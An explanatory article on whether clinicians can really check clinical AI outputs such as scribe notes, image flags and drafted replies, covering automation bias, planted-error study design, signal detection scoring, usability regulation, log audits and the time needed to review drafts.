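# Can Clinicians Check Clinical AI? Tool Design and the Human Verification It Assumes

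## What are clinicians asked to check, and what does checking take?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help care for patients. Some of it reads scans or estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating. Newer systems, built on the language models behind chatbots, write notes and letters or answer medical questions. According to Medical Protection (2025), which defends clinicians in legal disputes, clinicians are expected to supervise and sign off the output under most current frameworks for using these tools. Engineers call this a "human in the loop", and in medicine it is often called a "clinician in the loop".

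*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), lists the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization among the bodies that recommend having clinicians oversee AI. It gives the example of an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may get unnecessary care that could harm them. Overriding it requires the endocrinologist to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, overriding it will have delayed the patient's cancer treatment, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

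This case is easy in one respect, because the evidence is on the screen in front of the person who has to judge it. With other tools, the evidence is somewhere else or no longer exists.

### Four kinds of tool

To understand what checking takes, it helps more to sort AI tools by what the clinician has to compare the output with than by how regulators treat them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues sort healthcare AI partly by regulation: emergency-department risk scores (often built in-house and unregulated), diagnostic AI in radiology (regulated as a medical device), and generative AI in primary care (often general-purpose and unregulated).

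An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for a clinician to sign. The clinician has to check the draft against the conversation, which is usually over by the time the draft exists. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that this follows from the tool's purpose, which is to free the clinician to attend to the patient. The clinician then reviews the note from memory, perhaps late in the day and after several similar appointments. Software that summarises existing records raises a similar problem. The source is still available, but reading all of it is the work the summary was meant to save.

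Other tools draft replies to patients' messages, and the clinician has to compare the draft with the patient's chart. Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a tablet, and the draft reply is a polite yes, which is generally the correct answer. Whether it is correct for this patient may depend on a blood result from the day before, so the clinician can't judge the reply by its wording and has to look up the result.

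Clinicians check image and risk flags by reading the image or data themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist can look at a highlighted region and agree or disagree, but when the tool highlights nothing, the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check the result. A warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is even harder to check because it concerns something that may not have happened yet. The clinician can confirm that the vital signs and laboratory results are right and examine the patient, but no image can show whether the warning is correct.

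The last kind is decision support software that gives a clinician recommendations or answers about diagnosis, prevention or treatment for a particular patient. To check this advice, the clinician has to examine the evidence behind it and then judge whether that evidence fits the patient. The American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* lists data sources and the grading of the medical evidence among the things a physician may need for this. US law has a related concept, independent review, which concerns whether a clinician can examine the basis of a recommendation and so avoid relying mainly on the software.

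### What a check is, and what it looks for

Verifying an AI output here means comparing it with the evidence it should rest on, and correcting or rejecting it where the two disagree. For example, a doctor might notice that a drafted note gives the left knee, remember that the patient complained of the right one, and correct the note. Reading the note only for spelling and tone does not count as verification.

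Human oversight is wider than verification and covers the whole arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. In the head CT example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist who corrects one report is only part of that arrangement. A senior radiologist audits decisions, clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance over time, and a governance committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients. A hospital could have all of these safeguards and still have weak verification at the bedside. It could also have careful doctors who correct the same mistake every day while nobody tells the vendor.

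Reviewers look for two broad kinds of error. The first is added or altered content, meaning anything in the output that is false or unsupported. Some of it is plain invention, which a reader may spot quickly. Preston and colleagues worry more about subtle shifts in meaning, and suggest that a scribe could turn tentative talk into a definite action. For example, a note might record a referral as agreed when the doctor said only that it might be worth considering. The second kind is omission, where the output leaves out something that matters, such as a drug allergy missing from a discharge summary. Omissions are hard to spot because there is nothing on the page to look at, so the reviewer has to know, or look up, what should be there.

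Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because an automated system made it, makes both sorts harder to catch. An endocrinologist who had judged the thyroid nodule benign would show this bias by ordering a biopsy because of the flag, without looking at the images again. Changing one's mind after a second look is different, and often sensible. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. Reviewers see fewer errors from a better tool, so they may be less alert when one occurs.

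### Four conditions for a real check

Several groups have described what a reviewer needs. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that clinicians must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, be entitled to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to intervene. Gaube and colleagues start from signal detection theory, which treats the reviewer as someone searching for cues that something is wrong. They ask whether the cues are available, whether the reviewer notices and correctly interprets them, and then whether the reviewer is able to act and has a workable action to take. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information. These lists overlap considerably, and together they imply that a clinician signing off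 on a single output needs access to the evidence, enough time, the skill to spot an error, and the authority to act on it.

A reviewer's access to the evidence depends mostly on the tool's design. A scribe that keeps the transcript and links each sentence of the note to a passage in it gives the reviewer something to check against. Without a transcript or recording, the reviewer has to rely on memory. Some evidence never enters the tool at all, such as the nonverbal communication that Preston and colleagues mention. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes the discharge of newborn babies from intensive care, where judging whether a family is ready to go home draws on records, several professions, weeks of bedside observation and the parents themselves. Whoever signs an AI-drafted discharge summary is unlikely to know all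 of this.

Whether clinicians have enough time to check depends on staffing and scheduling, which set the minutes available, and on the tool's design, which determines how many minutes the check needs. The hospital and the maker are therefore both responsible for it. The way hospitals and vendors justify a tool can also reduce the time available. Preston and colleagues argue that when an organisation adopts scribes to save time, it may come to expect quick checking, even if nobody says so.

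The skill to check an AI's output comes largely from training and experience. A reviewer needs to know the medicine and how the particular tool tends to fail. Even qualified people can miss the signs. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports an experiment in which researchers steadily degraded an AI that classified heart sounds, and only 12.5% of 48 physicians volunteered that it had got worse. More training may not fix this, since Preston and colleagues read research across industries as suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a viable remedy for automation bias. Interface design can also help or hinder a reviewer by making a doubtful passage stand out or burying it in fluent prose.

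Authority comes mainly from the hospital, which decides whether a junior doctor or a nurse may reject an output and what happens next if they do. The maker supplies the means, such as a way to edit the output or switch the tool off. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example has full formal authority to override, the image, and presumably the skill, but the paperwork and legal exposure that come with overriding stand in the way. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by considering effort, economic cost and reputational harm when judging whether an intervention is feasible.

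For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act similarly divides responsibility for oversight between the maker and the institution, and the clinician depends on both. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the institution must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases in which the person who has to verify an output lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively. They think a single serious gap can be enough, and that a surplus of one condition doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Links from a summary to its sources, for example, do little for a reviewer who has no time to follow them. The conditions also depend on the task, so the same doctor may be well placed to check a drafted message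 but badly placed to check a discharge summary. This account is more theory than finding. It comes from 64 public Reddit threads, in which newborn discharge and AI documentation were discussed separately, and nobody observed AI at work in a neonatal unit. The study also kept counterexamples from the threads, in which some staff without the final say described oversight that worked because they had someone to escalate to.

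When a condition for checking is missing, a person may still sign off on output they did not, or could not, examine. This is called nominal review. *Beyond Automation* observes that a process can formally have a human in the loop and still be led by the machine in practice.

### Who answers for the errors?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Under this approach, they must also interpret each output in light of the patient's circumstances and oversee systems whose reasoning they cannot see. If they can't reliably detect and correct the errors, they become the final guarantors of safety without the means to guarantee it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the belief that clinicians can both care for patients and oversee AI "a fragile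 assumption".

This argument combines two claims, that clinicians will miss errors and that the burden falls on the wrong people. The second could be true even if clinicians missed very little. The thyroid case supports the second claim much better than the first, because the endocrinologist sees the disagreement at once and the difficulty is who has to resolve it.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), among others, had already raised the first worry in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. On the second, a legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the arrangement to a soccer team that sends everyone but the goalkeeper off the field. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, call human review "symbolic reassurance" and want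 liability to shift to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Clinicians seem less sure where responsibility belongs. Most participants in a British interview study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, agreed that clinicians should ultimately be responsible for outcomes, though one doctor who signs the treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice belongs to the developers.

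The case for review is stronger than these criticisms may suggest. As the legal scholar Nicholson Price writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a clinician in the room presumably knows the patient and the setting, and no central approval process can know either. Review also corrects many mistakes. Preston and colleagues, who are sceptics, grant that it may succeed in some or even many cases, and they describe clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes as real judgements about accuracy, completeness and emphasis. They object that frequent success does not make review dependable enough to count as a safety control. Researchers can measure how many errors get through, and the number may differ between tools.

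Relying on clinicians to check a tool can also speed up its deployment, because a tool that has to be safe with nobody checking it needs far more proof than one whose mistakes somebody will probably catch. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that the approach aims to offer safety while allowing faster deployment. Delay also postpones any benefits. Early studies that Preston and colleagues cite suggest that clinicians with scribes may spend less time updating notes and may be able to give patients more of their attention.

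Some arguments for keeping clinicians in charge do not depend on catching errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, consider weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome to be duties AI cannot take on, however accurate it becomes. In an international survey of endoscopy cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients also considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary.

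*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems. It adds that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Where the finding holds, an override is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a good reviewer has to leave sound outputs alone as well as catch faulty ones.

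Few of the critics want to end clinician oversight immediately. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price would have regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, with training and support, and in the longer run would evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes matching the amount of human oversight to the harm an error could do. Preston and colleagues question the order of work. A scribe could help the doctor recall and structure the consultation and leave the clinically significant judgements for the doctor to write, rather than writing the whole note for the doctor to correct.

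## How can a tool be tested for whether its users can catch its errors?

The most direct test is to show clinicians known errors and count how many they catch. In a planted-error study, researchers insert errors into some of a tool's outputs and have clinicians review the whole set as they would at work. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can score every decision. Nobody can do this in ordinary use, where an error that a clinician misses usually leaves no trace. Medical device makers also run usability tests before they sell a product, and hospitals can study the software's logs afterwards, but neither method measures detection as directly.

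### Planting the errors

The researchers first choose errors that would matter to a patient, and the mistakes of real tools are a good source. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors by three AI scribes already in use, includes several that would suit a test. In one case, the patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of about 7.7%, and the scribe wrote 7.0%. In another, the scribe recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's. In a third, the note contained no diagnosis, although the clinician had told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis. Some real errors are too easy to spot, and a study full of them would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. For example, the same census includes a temperature of 37°C that was recorded as 13.7°C, which a reviewer could spot without having heard the conversation.

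Researchers also need a rule for which differences count as errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a usable one in its prompt for an AI reviewer of notes. The prompt tells the reviewer to consider whether a clinician reading the note would understand the patient in a meaningfully different way than the conversation supports. Under this rule, changing an uncle's illness to a father's is an error, but changing "tummy" to "abdomen" is not. The rule works well for added or altered content because it starts from what the note contains. To plant an omission, a researcher has to start from the conversation and decide what a later reader would need to know.

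The researchers then insert the errors at a known rate and leave the other outputs sound. Without sound outputs, a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score. AI drafts also contain errors of their own, so the researchers have to check the outputs in which they planted nothing. Otherwise a reviewer who caught one of these errors would be marked down for a false alarm.

Reviewers should get the same interface and sources they would have at work. If the product keeps the transcript behind a tab, the study should too, and if the product deletes the recording, reviewers should work without it. Sources matter because some errors are invisible in the text. For example, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* points out that comparing a radiology report with the image can reveal errors that reading the report alone cannot. Testing in a hospital's live record system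 would be risky, so *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on AI for patient messages, recommends a separate, secure test platform that behaves realistically.

During the review, the researchers record what each clinician flags and changes, and how long the clinician takes. They need to record flags and corrections separately, because a clinician may notice that a dose is wrong but replace it with another wrong dose. A flag should count only if it concerns the planted error, since a clinician could object to a harmless sentence in a faulty note and miss the error.

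Results depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors seeded in 200 reports, but those errors included spelling mistakes, which take proofreading rather than verification to find. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* cites a study of head CT reports in which human readers caught between 33% and 69% of factual errors.

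### Changing one thing at a time

To measure the effect of one design feature, researchers can give two groups of clinicians the same notes with the same planted errors and change only that feature. For example, one group might see notes whose sentences link to the transcript, while the other sees the same notes without links. If the researchers assign clinicians to the groups at random, a difference in error detection too large to be chance is due to the links. The same method works for time limits (two minutes a note or no limit) and format (a page of prose or a short list of findings). If one group gets both the links and extra time, the researchers can't tell which helped.

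Clinicians differ a lot in how carefully they read, and in a small study this can hide the effect of a tool's design. Researchers can address this by having each clinician use both versions of the tool, on different notes and in varying order. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible omissions in AI-written summaries, using a randomised within-reader comparison. Three clinicians, all co-authors, read the source and the summary, highlighted important sentences that were missing, and edited the summary.

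The study's main measure counted an omission as covered if either the clinician highlighted it or the software flagged it, so it could rise even if clinicians ignored every flag. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and no clinician scored the edited summaries. To support a claim about verification, a study has to show that fewer errors remain in what the clinician signs.

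### Ideal and working conditions

Researchers can run the same study under ideal or working conditions. In the ideal version, they warn reviewers that some notes contain errors, give them unlimited time and prevent interruptions. In the working version, reviewers get no warning and have a normal workload, so they might check a note after their ninth appointment of the day, with messages waiting.

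If clinicians miss errors even when they are warned and unhurried, giving them more time at work is unlikely to help. Either the tool does not show them the evidence, or they lack the skill to see what is wrong. Researchers can test which explanation is right by placing the relevant passage of the transcript beside the note. If clinicians then catch the error, they had the skill but the tool had not shown them the evidence.

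Suppose clinicians catch 85% of errors under ideal conditions and 50% under working conditions. They clearly have the evidence and skill to catch most errors, so the drop must come from time, attention or workflow. Teaching them more medicine would do little to reduce it. A hospital that bought the tool because of the 85% figure would also greatly underestimate how many errors its staff miss.

Clinicians may catch fewer errors when they are short of time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, lists time pressure among the things that can make them more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. In an education study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer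 and found this ineffective and frustrating. They knew they were looking for errors, so a lack of warning does not explain their difficulty.

If a study removes the warning and adds time pressure at the same time, researchers can't tell which change worsened clinicians' performance. To find out, they would need to test all four combinations of warning or no warning and time limit or no time limit, which would require more clinicians.

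It is also hard to test clinicians without warning them, because they have to consent to research and a consent form that mentions planted errors would alert them. With an ethics committee's approval, researchers can describe the study in general terms and explain the planted errors afterwards. If they plant errors in real patients' records, they must also remove every missed error before anybody acts on it. Simulated patients avoid that danger, but clinicians who know that someone is watching may read more carefully than usual.

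### Scoring the test

Suppose clinicians review 200 notes, 20 of which contain a planted error, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound notes | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%.

Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer can raise the detection rate by flagging more notes. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues use in their account of oversight, therefore combines the two rates into one measure of how well reviewers tell faulty notes from sound ones and another of how readily they flag notes. Both measures use a function called z, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.253 and z(5%) is about −1.645.

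The ability to tell faulty from sound is called d-prime:

d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.90

A d-prime of zero means that reviewers flag sound notes as often as faulty ones, so their flags carry no information. Readiness to flag is called the criterion, or c:

c = −0.5 × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −0.5 × (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

A positive c means that reviewers lean towards letting notes pass, and a negative c means that they lean towards flagging them.

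D-prime and c are useful for comparing designs. For example, a new version of the tool that highlights doubtful passages might raise the detection rate from 60% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 12%. D-prime would fall slightly, to about 1.85, and c would fall to about 0.25. The highlights would have made clinicians more willing to flag notes but no better at telling which ones are wrong. A hospital might still want this version if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

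The formulas fail when a reviewer scores 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, apply a common correction, replacing 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of notes used to calculate the rate. Under this rule, a reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors scores 97.5%.

Twenty faulty notes are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the clinicians might miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. The interval should be wider still if only a few clinicians reviewed all the notes, because one careless person could account for several of the misses. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side would take more than 90 faulty notes.

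Suppose that 5% of a scribe's drafts contain an important error, and that clinicians catch 60% of these. They would miss the other 40%, so 2% of all notes would be signed with an important error in them. A doctor who signs 100 notes a week would sign two faulty ones. The same doctor would flag about eight notes a week, but about five of those would be sound, and these false alarms would take up time.

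### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The 2% figure assumes that clinicians who caught 60% of errors when one note in ten was faulty will still catch 60% when only one in twenty is. Research on visual search gives some reason to doubt this. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how often one is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

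Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Expertise does not seem to protect against it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists are susceptible too. Radiologists often look for very rare targets, and screening mammography in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

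Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People wanted more evidence before reporting a target, and their criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d-prime, did not change reliably. According to a leading theory, people also give up searching sooner.

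If d-prime in the worked example stayed at 1.90 and c rose from 0.70 to 1.20, an amount chosen only for illustration, the detection rate would fall from 60% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 5% to under 2%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the share of all notes signed with an error would rise from 2% to 3%. The review would feel smoother to clinicians because they would raise fewer false alarms, even though they would be missing more errors.

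A study with many planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If half the notes are faulty, people soon learn to expect an error and keep looking until they find one. Realistic error rates require many more notes. To include 90 faulty notes, researchers need 1,800 notes at a rate of 5% and 9,000 at 1%. Most studies will have to compromise, so they should always report the rate of planted errors alongside the detection rate.

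It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI-written notes. Searching an image is different from comparing a note with a conversation, and clinicians who sign a note seldom find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got that feedback after every trial. In one task they review, spotting cancerous blood cells, neither novices nor experts shifted significantly without feedback. In some classification tasks, people without feedback even shifted the opposite way, counting more things as targets when real ones became rare. A reviewer who did the same might start flagging trivial differences in wording. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

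The jump from 7% to 30% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors clinicians will miss in AI notes, but it is a good reason not to assume that a detection rate will hold when errors become rarer. Researchers should also avoid telling reviewers how they did after each note, unless the real product would.

A hospital could try to keep its reviewers alert by planting extra errors in routine work, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

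### What makers of medical devices already test

Makers of medical devices have long tested how people use their products, a practice called human factors or usability engineering. The international standard is IEC 62366-1. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes non-binding recommendations, most fully in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but according to the consultancy Research Collective, the changes mostly concern definitions and paperwork and leave the process largely as it was.

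The maker first lists what users do with the device and identifies the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. It then recruits at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group, normally excluding its own employees. Participants get the same training as real users, followed by a gap so that some of it can fade. They then use the final design in a realistic simulation, which may include dim lighting, alarms and distractions. The FDA does not accept tests in which participants think aloud, because people do not do this in real use. Rare situations belong in the test if a mistake in them could cause serious harm.

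When a participant makes a mistake, the maker looks for the root cause by observing and interviewing participants. A reviewer who missed an error in a note might say they never found the transcript, or that they found it but ran out of time, and these problems need different fixes. The maker must then provide data showing that its fix works, even if the fix is only better instructions or more training.

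This comes close to a planted-error study under working conditions, but its purpose is to discover problems. Fifteen people are enough to discover many kinds, since a difficulty that affects one user in ten has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once. They are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If each saw one faulty output and nine caught it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 80%. The 2016 guidance also advises against timing tasks unless the maker has defined them in advance as time-critical. That is sensible for most devices, but a test may then never establish whether clinicians have time for the check.

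Whether "notice that the output is wrong" counts as a critical task depends largely on the maker. The FDA's definition seems to cover it, because a patient could suffer serious harm if a tool misses a bleed on a CT scan and the radiologist doesn't notice. Missing the tool's error also fits the 2016 definition of a use error, which includes a failure to act as the manufacturer expected, provided that the device's own failure was not the sole cause. A maker that relies on clinicians to review every output has said what it expects of them. But the maker lists the tasks in its own risk analysis. It might list opening the result, reading the score and deciding what to do, and it could test all of these using only correct outputs.

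In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recognised that users may be unable to verify a device's recommendations easily and independently. If makers use a usability evaluation to show that they have controlled risks related to information, the draft says the evaluation should demonstrate that users can find and apply that information. For more complex devices, it suggests a clinical study of how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. But a clinician can find, understand and apply a recommendation that is wrong, so such tests would measure error detection only if some of the outputs were faulty.

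Updating a tool's algorithm can change which errors its users need to catch. At a July 2026 briefing on the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the maker improves the algorithm without changing the interface, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a brief summary about human factors. This makes sense if the concern is whether people can use the interface, but the new algorithm may miss different lesions. The guidance covers only what makers submit, and FDA staff stressed that makers should consider human factors during development in any case.

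*Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises usability frameworks such as IEC 62366-1 for concentrating on laboratory settings rather than real-world use. Regulators' expectations for usability validation also don't cover tools that they do not treat as medical devices.

### What software logs can show

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can audit its logs. Three common measures are the time between opening a draft and signing it, the share of drafts that clinicians accept unedited, and the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final version. Log audits are inexpensive, cover every clinician and involve no deception. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance and message length as common measures in research on AI-drafted replies. *Artificial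 Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared how long clinicians spent reading and writing before and during a pilot. Physician's Weekly reports that the clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. It is unclear from that figure alone whether they read and rejected the other 80% or never looked at them.

Edit distance measures how much text a user changed, not how clinically important the changes were. Changing an HbA1c from 7.0% to 7.7% alters one character, while making a greeting friendlier may alter thirty. A doctor who rewords every note but never checks a number would therefore have a high edit distance and appear to be checking carefully.

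An unedited draft also doesn't prove that the clinician failed to read it, because most drafts may need no changes. If clinicians edit a note only when they think it contains an error, and the scribe's drafts are faulty 5% of the time, a doctor who reads nothing leaves 100% of drafts unedited and a perfect reviewer leaves 95%. The clinicians in the worked example miss two errors in five but also change some sound notes, so they leave about 92% unedited. Ranking reviewers by how many notes they edit would therefore place these clinicians above the perfect reviewer.

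A short time to sign is more informative than a long one. Nobody can read a 600-word note in four seconds, so a log full of such times is good evidence that doctors are signing notes without really reviewing them. A long time proves little, because the draft may have sat open while the doctor took a phone call. A short time can also mislead if the doctor had already read the draft in another window.

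Hospitals can learn more by combining logs with ratings of the notes themselves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor reported how much of the text they edited, and physicians also rated 356 of the notes for four types of error, scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. Having both measures lets a hospital compare edits with errors, but if physicians rate the notes from their own consultations, neither measure will include an error they overlook.

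An independent auditor can measure how often clinicians catch a tool's errors if the hospital keeps each consultation's recording, draft note and signed note. The auditor compares the draft with the recording to find errors, then counts how many remain in the signed note. This gives a detection rate for the tool's real errors, at their natural frequency, during clinicians' ordinary work. The audit is slow because, if 5% of drafts contain an error, the auditor would have to check about 400 consultations to find 20 errors.

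## Do clinicians have time to check what the tool produces?

A clinician who uses an AI scribe saves time only if checking and correcting the draft takes less time than writing the note from scratch. For one note, the time budget is:

Net time saved = time to write the note unaided − (time to read the draft + time to compare it with its sources + time to fix it)

Comparing the note with the consultation is the easiest step to leave out. The note looks the same whether or not anyone has done this, so a busy clinician can skip it to save time.

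### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a consultation lasts 15 minutes and the doctor and patient speak a combined 140 words a minute. The transcript is then 2,100 words long and takes almost nine minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The scribe's 400-word note takes 1 minute 40 seconds at the same speed.

Reading both the draft note and the whole transcript takes more than ten minutes. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider how long a typical note took them. The 177 who replied reported an average of 6.7 minutes before they had a scribe and 4.7 minutes with one. A doctor who needed 6.7 minutes to write a note would lose almost four minutes by reading both the draft and the transcript, even if nothing needed fixing, but would save five minutes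 by reading only the draft. A clinician who signs a scribe's note is therefore usually checking it against memory.

Looking up only the doubtful statements is much quicker than reading everything. A doctor who wonders whether the patient really said 20 milligrams, for example, can search the transcript for the name of the drug. This works for added or altered content but not for omissions, because the doctor has no statement to look up.

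Omissions are also common. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents read aloud with a researcher playing the patient. Two commercial scribes drafted the notes, and the residents looked for errors. They found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, in 31 of the 44 drafts. The count would leave out any omission that the residents overlooked.

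Clinicians have even less time to check AI summaries of existing records. To check one fully, a doctor has to read the same records they would have read to write it unaided, so the tool can save at most the time spent writing.

### How long do clinicians spend on a draft?

In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of ambient voice technology, another name for AI scribes, and found few measurements of editing time. In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For its account of editing times, the review jointly cites *The value of simulation testing for the evaluation of ambient digital scribes* by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) and a comparison by Foo and colleagues of AI scribes with human documentation in simulated general practice. The mean editing time is two-thirds of the 6.7 minutes that the Swedish clinicians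 said they needed to write a note, but only about half the time needed to read the transcript in the worked example.

Software logs from the Swedish provider show shorter times. Among the notes that clinicians edited, the median editing time was 93 seconds and the mean was 226 seconds. The logs measured the time from the first edit to the last, which includes interruptions between edits but not reading before the first one. If a doctor read a draft for two minutes and then corrected one dose, the log would record a few seconds at most.

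Clinicians left a further 138,196 notes unedited, or 37% of all the notes the scribe generated, although Sanmark and colleagues also give a figure of about 42%. Some clinicians accepted drafts unchanged, some edited them later in the medical record system, and some discarded them and started again. The researchers had no data on how many did each, so they could not tell from the logs how often clinicians signed a note without reading it. Some of the researchers worked for the scribe's maker, but the one who ran the statistics did not.

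Clinicians did not edit faster with practice. The median editing time was 84 seconds in their first two months with the scribe and about the same afterwards. Editing on a phone or other mobile device took roughly twice as long as on a desktop computer, so a clinician who reviews notes on a phone between patients gets less checking done in the same time.

Two smaller studies timed other parts of the work. In a primary care trial, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, clinicians spent an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length revising the draft, or about 2.3 minutes for a 15-minute appointment. In a simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut the time doctors spent documenting from 329 to 100 seconds per visit. But doctors without a scribe did much of their typing while the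 patient was there. They needed another 155 seconds on average after the conversation ended, compared with 209 seconds for doctors with a scribe. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but if it is real, the scribe frees the doctor's attention during the visit and adds work before the next one.

Averages can also leave out the worst drafts. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Patterson, Kovacs and Lees, 2025) describes a palliative care pilot in which two residents obtained 19 usable drafts. They gave up on two of these because each needed more than an hour of editing. The timing comparison covered only the other 17, so it understates how much editing the tool required.

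### How much time do the tools save overall?

Randomised trials estimate the net time saving better than before-and-after comparisons. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to no scribe for two months. Physicians assigned Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while those assigned Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect per scribed visit may be larger.

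Doctors may spend less time on notes because they type less, which is the purpose of the tool, or because they give the finished note less attention than they gave notes they wrote themselves. The time measurement alone can't distinguish these causes. The physicians in this trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so the notes did need checking.

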